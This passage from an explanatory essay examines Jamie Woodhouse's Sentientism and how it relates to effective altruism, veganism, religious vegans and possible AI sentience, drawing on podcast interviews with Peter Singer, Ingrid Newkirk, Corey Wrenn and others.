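A Christian who buys malaria nets because trials show that they save lives is following EA's principles, but her belief in God would still exclude her from Sentientism. Woodhouse conceded on the forum that religiously motivated effective altruists would probably disagree with him. Singer told him that such people use evidence and reasoning but "leave evidence & reason at the door" for some of their religious beliefs. Singer also suggested that Woodhouse might want to embrace religious people who sympathise with animals and bring them towards Sentientism.

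Woodhouse answered that accepting unfounded beliefs in some areas makes it harder to challenge them where they do harm. That is a reason to argue with religious people about contraception or assisted dying, both of which Singer raised in the conversation, but it is not a reason for EA to want fewer Christians buying nets.

Woodhouse holds that Sentientism entails veganism, which would exclude far more effective altruists than Sentientism's naturalism would. Of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 survey, 25.5% were vegan and 20.3% vegetarian. Another 24.1% were cutting down on animal products, and 25.4% were omnivores. The organisers don't know how well respondents represent the movement, and suspect that less involved members are less likely to answer. Still, these figures weaken the claim that effective altruists' values match those of Sentientism, at least if what people do counts as part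 of their values.

Singer says some effective altruists defend eating meat by asking why they should be vegan if donating to an effective animal charity might do more good. He replies, "why not do both?" A vegan reduces demand for meat and also sets an example. Singer himself became a vegetarian after having lunch with one. A sentientist who accepts Woodhouse's minimum can reply more simply that if eating a chicken is a needless harm, a donation that spares ten other chickens doesn't make it necessary.

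Calculation can also show which changes in diet help most. Greenberg cited estimates by the writer Julia Galef that a chicken raised for meat provides about 3,000 calories, while a dairy cow provides about 17 million over its life. Replacing chicken with cheese therefore means that far fewer animals are farmed. Woodhouse said that such comparisons are difficult for people who think the whole industry should not exist, but he accepted them. He warned that people who give up beef for the climate often switch to chicken, which greatly increases the number of animals killed per meal.

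### AI sentience

Woodhouse and many effective altruists think that artificial minds could matter morally. Woodhouse told Greenberg that sentience is a class of information processing, "so far biological, but in the future, who knows". In June 2022 Singer said that conscious machines might be several decades away, but that people would have to give them moral status. Both spoke before ChatGPT made the question familiar to the public.

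To judge whether an animal is sentient, Woodhouse looks for an evolutionary history shared with humans, behaviour that suggests experience, and a brain and nervous system like ours. A chatbot has no such history and no nervous system, so almost all the evidence would have to come from its behaviour. His naturalism requires him to keep an open mind about machines, but he has much less evidence for judging them than for judging hens.

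Anthis has made artificial minds his main subject. Into AI Safety's *Thinking Through "Digital Minds" w/ Jacy Reese-Anthis* describes his move from animal welfare to AI research, which he regards as part of the same effort to expand moral concern. By 2023 the Sentience Institute was devoting most of its research to digital minds, partly because they could one day be extremely numerous. Schwitzgebel later argued on the institute's podcast that companies that create sentient machines should make the machines' sentience obvious to users, so that people respond to them appropriately.

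An older page on the Sentientism website calls humans and other animals "the clear priority". People who campaign for farmed animals may well resent that machines which might never feel anything get concern that hens don't. The institute's argument from numbers also depends on its estimate of the chance that such machines will be sentient, and nobody knows that chance. But a sentientist could reasonably side with either the institute or the website, since sentientism doesn't rank causes.

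Woodhouse has also considered what values AI should have. Seldon Crisis' *Beyond Asimov's Humanism with Jamie Woodhouse* covers potential AI minds and the alignment of AI with ethical frameworks. In an EA Forum discussion of values that might become locked in for the long term, Woodhouse asked whether a naturalistic way of forming beliefs should be locked in alongside compassion. A naturalist ought to be wary of locking in anything, but a habit of revising one's beliefs is safer to lock in than most things.

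### Singer and other guests

Singer's support matters most, because his writing helped inspire EA and he accepts the label. His tile on the website's wall, Sentientism's *Peter Singer*, begins with a first-person statement that he is a sentientist "because all suffering matters morally" and because only evidence and reason let us really understand the world. In the first of his two podcast episodes, released in May 2023 on the day he published *Animal Liberation Now*, he said that Sentientism is the right view about "what really matters in itself".

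Singer, the best-known person to call himself a sentientist, is unsure whether the ban on needless killing rules out every kind of farm. He finds it a difficult philosophical question whether it is bad to raise hens that live happily for some years and then kill them, since the hens would otherwise never have lived. Woodhouse thinks that once people have created a hen, they owe it moral consideration, and that killing it against its interest in living is wrong whatever they had planned. Singer called this "a genuine disagreement" and said he was much more ambivalent.

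Woodhouse also asked Singer about common criticisms of EA, including that it loses sight of individuals and prefers charities and technical fixes to democratic action. Singer thought many of these criticisms rested on misunderstandings. He pointed to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people money without telling them how to spend it. Asked about the complaint that EA ignores global capitalism, he said effective altruists would be very open to a plan for getting rid of it, but that he had not seen a good one.

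Several younger effective altruists have accepted the label too. Anthis was a guest in June 2021, and Sentientism's *Jacy Reese Anthis* describes him as "happy to identify" as a sentientist. Harris has a tile on the wall. The tennis professional Marcus Daniell, who founded High Impact Athletes to promote effective giving, says in the title quote of his Sentientism episode that he would now consider himself a sentientist.

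Other guests have a looser connection. Tobias Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering and works on s-risks, possible futures with suffering on an enormous scale. Kat Woods has co-founded several charities and works to make advanced AI turn out well for all sentient beings. Both have interests close to Woodhouse's.

Woodhouse and Singer also appear in a video about sentientism by the YouTube channel A Happier World, along with Luke Hecht of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies how to improve the lives of wild animals. The presenter uses research by the charity Faunalytics to suggest that viewers avoid chicken, fish and eggs first, and recommends giving to effective animal charities.

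## Sentientism and the vegan and animal rights movements

Most vegans already live much as Woodhouse thinks sentientists should, though they may have quite different reasons, which the vegan movement leaves to each person. The Vegan Society's *Definition of veganism* describes a way of living that seeks to exclude animal exploitation and cruelty to animals "as far as is possible and practicable". The society, a British charity, had adopted this definition by 1988 and has changed only the phrasing since. It supports people who go vegan for the environment as readily as those who object to farming animals.

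### Animals or sentient beings

The Vegan Society's definition covers animals, while Woodhouse cares about anything that can have experiences. In Sentientism's guide to related philosophies, he suggests sea sponges as animals that sentientists might leave out. A vegan wouldn't buy a natural bath sponge, which is a sea sponge's skeleton, but a sentientist who was confident that sponges feel nothing could. Some activists wouldn't make this exception because they think every animal is sentient. *Vocabulary*, a glossary by the Indian animal group Beauty Without Cruelty, counts sea sponges as animals and defines animal rights as acknowledging that all living creatures other than humans are sentient.

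Oysters and mussels are harder to judge, because they have nerves but no real brain. The Vegan Society lists shellfish among the foods all vegans avoid. Sentientists have to weigh the evidence, and many give an animal the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear. Corey Wrenn, a vegan sociologist at the University of Kent, favoured caution about clams and oysters in her Sentientism podcast episode, *Vegan stuff is going to be hot!* But a sentientist who thought a mussel almost certainly felt nothing could eat one with a clear conscience.

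The definition of veganism wouldn't cover a sentient machine, because a machine isn't an animal, but sentientists would have to give it moral consideration. Individual vegans may still be interested in whether machines are sentient. LSE's *Jonathan Birch interviews with Ed Winters* describes a conversation between Birch, a philosopher, and Winters, a vegan activist, about whether AI is sentient.

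These differences hardly matter for farming, since cows, pigs, chickens and fish are animals and, on the evidence Woodhouse accepts, also sentient. He told Claudia Hirtenfelder, who hosts the animal studies podcast *The Animal Turn*, that the unclear cases are worth studying but must not distract people from the obvious ones. A vegan and a sentientist who followed his advice would avoid the same supermarket products, except perhaps mussels, whose sentience is uncertain.

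Opponents of speciesism reject species as grounds for giving a being less consideration, but they can do so without agreeing on what would be good grounds. Someone could consistently exclude mice because they can't reason, provided she also excluded every human who can't. Sentientism makes sentience the criterion.

Richard Ryder's painism also has a positive test, the capacity to feel pain, broadly defined to include fear and boredom. According to Woodhouse's guide, painists recognise only negative experiences, though Sentientism's FAQ says only that Ryder gives suffering more weight. Suppose an animal sanctuary could build a mud pool for pigs that are already content. The pigs would enjoy it, so a sentientist would have a reason to build it, but a painist who counted only suffering would not, because the pigs aren't suffering without it.

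### Must a sentientist be vegan?

Woodhouse argues for veganism from the sentientist minimum, that nobody should needlessly harm or kill a sentient being. Farming harms and kills animals, and most people can eat well without animal products, so most people should give them up. In *The Core Argument for Veganism*, Bruers (2015) derives a duty to be vegan from a similarly small set of assumptions, and says that anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which assumption they reject.

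When Park asked whether a sentientist must be vegan, Woodhouse said "I would suggest so", and that sentientists who disagree have made mistakes. His guide attributes their position to cognitive dissonance or akrasia (acting against one's better judgement). These explanations fit a man who thinks buying bacon is wrong and buys it anyway, but not someone who keeps rescued hens and eats the eggs they would have laid anyway, because she thinks this harms nobody. She and the mussel-eater disagree with Woodhouse about what causes harm, and they may be right. So his argument supports giving up nearly all animal products, which is slightly less than veganism requires.

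In *Sentientism with Jamie Woodhouse*, her 2022 interview with him, Hirtenfelder imagined dairy farmers who say they love their cows, think milking them is compassionate and call themselves sentientists. Woodhouse answered that anyone can claim a worldview, but the farmers' beliefs would have to fit the evidence. Elsewhere, he has criticised farmers for artificially impregnating animals and separating them from their families. A farmer who did neither, and never sent a cow to slaughter, would have a better claim to the label but would probably struggle to make a living.

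The argument also depends on the nutritional claim that people don't need animal products. Park asked Woodhouse whether he would stop being a vegan if scientists agreed that people needed animal products to be healthy. Woodhouse said he didn't know. He found the scenario almost inconceivable, because meat is a collection of nutrients that people can get elsewhere, and compared it to asking whether humanists would become cannibals if their health required it. But if people did need meat, the sentientist minimum would allow them to eat it. His hesitation suggests that he holds a stricter view, that human need doesn't always justify killing an animal.

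Park then suggested a compromise in which everyone ate fewer animal products without giving them up. Woodhouse agreed that this would be an improvement, just as it would be if people became a bit less racist, but thought that any argument for cutting down was also an argument for stopping. This is true if the reason for cutting down is the harm to each animal, but not if someone eats less meat to reduce her emissions, because a little meat may add hardly anything to them.

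Park objected to the comparison with racism. She said racism harms other humans, whereas all humans can share in the benefits of animal products, and much of the world's food culture depends on them. Woodhouse replied that a racist could also point to the benefits of racism while ignoring its victims. He doesn't think taste or custom can justify harming an animal. His reply is sound if animals count morally, as every sentientist agrees they do. But he may still understate the loss, since a festival dish can be one of a family's few links to dead grandparents. People can, however, keep much of a food culture while changing the ingredients. Laura Chepner, the Vegan Society's education officer, told Woodhouse that she still values Jewish tradition and food, although she questions celebrating life by eating lamb chops.

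Woodhouse expects substitutes to remove the conflict eventually, and thinks cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, would solve any nutritional problem. Sentientists would have no reason to refuse it if producers could make it without harming an animal. Vegans might still refuse it, because the Vegan Society's dietary definition excludes anything "derived wholly or partly from animals". Wrenn also seems unconvinced, judging by the title of an essay on in-vitro meat listed in Wrenn's *Science, Skepticism & Atheism*.

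Another objection is that many farm animals would never have lived if nobody had bred them for food. Woodhouse answers that the same argument would permit farming toddlers, as long as they had short, happy lives before slaughter. This rules out the simple claim that giving someone life entitles you to take it. A critic could still argue that killing a toddler is worse because she can look forward to her future. A similar question left Singer ambivalent about happy hens. The objection also applies only to farms whose animals have lives worth living.

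### Religious vegans

Many vegans act from religious belief. Jains, Hindus and Buddhists share the principle of ahimsa, or non-harm, which Woodhouse calls an ancient source of sentientism. The zoologist and vegan writer Jordi Casamitjana described veganism on the podcast as "the secular manifestation of Ahimsa". But a Jain who refuses to harm animals because of a faith in rebirth would not meet Sentientism's requirement of naturalism.

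Critics ask whether this excludes people who should be allies. The FAQ says that sentientists welcome compassion whatever its source, and that some religions extend it to all sentient beings, but it calls naturalism "a more solid ethical grounding". Since Sentientism has no membership, being excluded has no practical effect on a Jain, but she may reasonably find the welcome a little condescending.

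It is hard to say whether her ethics are less secure. She might stop protecting ants if she lost her faith, but a sentientist might also stop if new evidence suggested that ants feel nothing. Woodhouse would regard that openness to evidence as a strength. Ingrid Newkirk, PETA's president, told him that some Jains run slaughterhouses and that even monks who follow St Francis of Assisi eat animals. Religious teaching doesn't guarantee kindness to animals, but neither does naturalism, since most humanists eat animal products.

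Jimmy Videle, the vegan farmer on Sentientism's list of near misses, is a better example for Woodhouse's case. In a podcast episode whose notes appear on Woodhouse's Apple page, Videle described his animist belief that every living being has a breath or soul, and said that "a bacterium is as sentient as I am". Anyone who applied this consistently would have trouble justifying antibiotics. Mistaken beliefs about the world can therefore distort a person's view of who matters. That is a good reason to use evidence when judging sentience, but it doesn't show that a vegan must stop believing in heaven.

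The legal scholar Gary Francione argues that sentience alone is enough to give an animal the right not to be property. *The Real Reason For Interest in Plant Sentience*, an essay on his website Abolitionist Approach, uses evidence to deny that plants have minds, arguing that they react to things without responding as an animal would. Accepting these arguments does not require giving up religious belief.

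Naturalism may exclude fewer vegans than one would expect, at least in the United States. In *Atheism in the American Animal Rights Movement*, Wrenn (2019) reported a survey of 287 American vegans, of whom 55% were atheists and 18% agnostics. Among the atheists, 89% had gone vegan for ethical reasons, compared with 75% of the other respondents. Wrenn recruited respondents through vegan Facebook groups and animal studies mailing lists, so they may not represent vegans in general. Only 24 were Christians, and Jains, Hindus and Buddhists weren't counted separately. Wrenn also didn't ask how respondents' beliefs about religion affected their veganism. She cites an older study of animal rights protesters, which found that about half were atheist or agnostic.

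Wrenn thinks the movement has neglected atheists, its most receptive audience. She suspects that its leaders avoid appealing to them because Americans distrust both atheists and vegans, and a campaign associated with both might be doubly distrusted. Her argument supports recruiting atheists, which campaigners could do without excluding anyone else. By contrast, the philosopher Tom Regan, who made a secular case for animal rights, also produced a documentary in the 1980s on how religion could support them.

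Woodhouse's concern about evidence is nearly as old as organised veganism. According to Wrenn, the Vegan Society used its early editorials to tell activists to back up their claims and avoid the spirituality and astrology common in rival vegetarian literature. Not all atheist vegans want a combined worldview. Stephen Knight, who hosts the *Godless Spellchecker* podcast, is vegan and seems to fit the definition of a sentientist, but the notes to his conversation with Woodhouse, reposted by Sentientism, describe him as hesitant to add particular ethical commitments to atheism.

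### Humans, vaccines and wild animals

Woodhouse also thinks that some animal advocates have become so cynical about humanity's record that they "have lost compassion for humans". He told Park that he finds this understandable but wants to remind them that humans are sentient too. His guide says that Sentientism rejects discrimination between groups of humans as well as between species. A chocolate bar without milk satisfies the vegan dietary definition even if children were forced to pick the cocoa, but a sentientist would have to consider the harm to those children when deciding whether to buy it.

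It is unclear how common the problem is. In *Trump Veganism*, Wrenn (2017) notes that people often stereotype American vegans as apathetic to human suffering, and that the movement has historically failed to build alliances with other social justice movements. In the survey she reported in 2019, 29% of those who answered agreed that activists should put "nonhumans first" over competing human causes, while 39% disagreed. Religious respondents were more likely to agree than atheists and agnostics. Wrenn associates the slogan with misanthropy in some cases, but a person can campaign mainly for hens without disliking people. Three-quarters of respondents supported involvement with other movements, which doesn't suggest widespread indifference to humans.

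Newkirk and Woodhouse differ over what people might eventually do for wild animals. Woodhouse told Park that he wants humanity to survive partly because people might one day relieve the enormous suffering in nature. Newkirk accepts that such suffering would continue in a perfectly vegan world, but calls it "too thorny" and none of our business until "we've cleaned our own house". Someone can support both positions for now, since ending farming would be most of the work under either.

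Sentientism's naturalism leads Woodhouse to criticise fellow vegans over conspiracy theories. He discussed how to talk to vegans who believe them on *Freedom of Species*, a programme on the Australian community radio station 3CR. The episode's links covered vaccine mandates and climate change denial. A vegan who refuses a vaccine because she thinks it contains a tracking device has a false belief, whereas one who refuses it because its makers tested it on animals has a moral objection that other vegans can debate. The Vegan Society advises people not to avoid prescribed medicines, because a vegan who looks after herself is an asset to the movement.

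Distrust of science has a long history among animal advocates. Wrenn describes Victorian campaigners who saw scientists use their growing authority to defend experiments on live animals. Some opposed vaccination because it relied on these experiments, and because governments might vaccinate the poor instead of improving their living conditions. Vegans today can accept vaccines and still have good reason to question a laboratory's account of how it treats its mice.

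### Sentience as a human yardstick

Other activists think Sentientism is too human-centred. Simorgh's *Being or sensing/feeling … ?*, a short text from an antispeciesist website, maintains that people can't measure life or sentience "from a strictly human angle". It calls for a basic respect that doesn't try to define other beings too closely. Alberro's *Beyond Zoocentrism* also argues that the emphasis PETA and the Vegan Society place on sentient animals draws rigid lines between humans, animals and plants, leaves out other members of the living world and ends up reinforcing the idea that humans are exceptional.

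Hirtenfelder asked Woodhouse whether sentientism was just another exercise in drawing boundaries. Woodhouse replied that he worries much more about excluding sentient beings than about others who include things that aren't sentient. But he saw a danger in caring about ecosystems for their own sake, because conservationists can be quick to cull wild animals to protect a habitat.

Humans devise the ways of detecting an animal's pain, but the pain exists whether or not anyone detects it. The activists have a stronger point about accuracy. Because Woodhouse looks for nervous systems and behaviour like ours, he will tend to misjudge the beings least like us. Giving unclear cases the benefit of the doubt reduces this risk, but people still have to decide which cases are unclear. But a rule that defines nothing doesn't help someone choose between eating lentils and eating lamb.

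### Guests and hosts

Animal advocates have been among the podcast's most frequent guests. The animal rights author Kim Stallwood appeared in 2021 and wrote afterwards, in his piece *Sentientism Podcast*, that the conversation touched on issues he doesn't normally discuss in public. Wrenn, who had appeared that January, grew up as an atheist in the American Bible Belt and told Woodhouse that parts of animal advocacy rely on dogma and an almost religious faith.

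Newkirk's episode, Sentientism's *Let’s make a world with less suffering today!*, came out in August 2022. She recalled a convent boarding school whose nuns she found barbaric, and said she was not afraid to call herself an atheist. She also described helping an abandoned pig and cooking pork chops the same evening, when "the penny dropped". Her profile, Sentientism's *Ingrid Newkirk*, says that being vegan implies a sentiocentric moral scope and that being an atheist implies a naturalistic worldview. Neither implication holds under Woodhouse's own definitions, since a vegan may care only about animals and an atheist may believe in ghosts. Newkirk probably meets both criteria, but the profile doesn't quote her accepting the sentientist label.

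Chepner appeared in Sentientism's *A Truly Humane Education* in April 2024. She trains teachers to include vegan pupils, and began this work after her daughter's school refused to provide a vegan lunch. She and Woodhouse discussed teaching veganism and sentientism in lessons on religion and worldviews. The education group VinE already presents ethical veganism as a worldview that people can reach by religious or non-religious routes. Sentientism's notes on a conversation with VinE's founder, Michelle St John, list Sentientism as one of the non-religious routes.

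Tobias Leenaert, a Belgian advocate and effective altruist who co-founded ProVeg International, is harder to classify. Sentientism's *Tobias Leenaert* describes him as having a naturalistic worldview but being open to "something more". That need not disqualify him as a sentientist, because a naturalist can stay open to what future evidence might show.

Vegan and animal studies podcasters have also hosted Woodhouse on their shows. Mariann Sullivan interviewed him for the Our Hen House episode *Sentientism ft. Jamie Woodhouse* (2021). According to the episode description, his worldview "encompasses vegan values". He appeared on *The Animal Turn* in 2022, by which time he had discussed Sentientism on about 20 podcasts.
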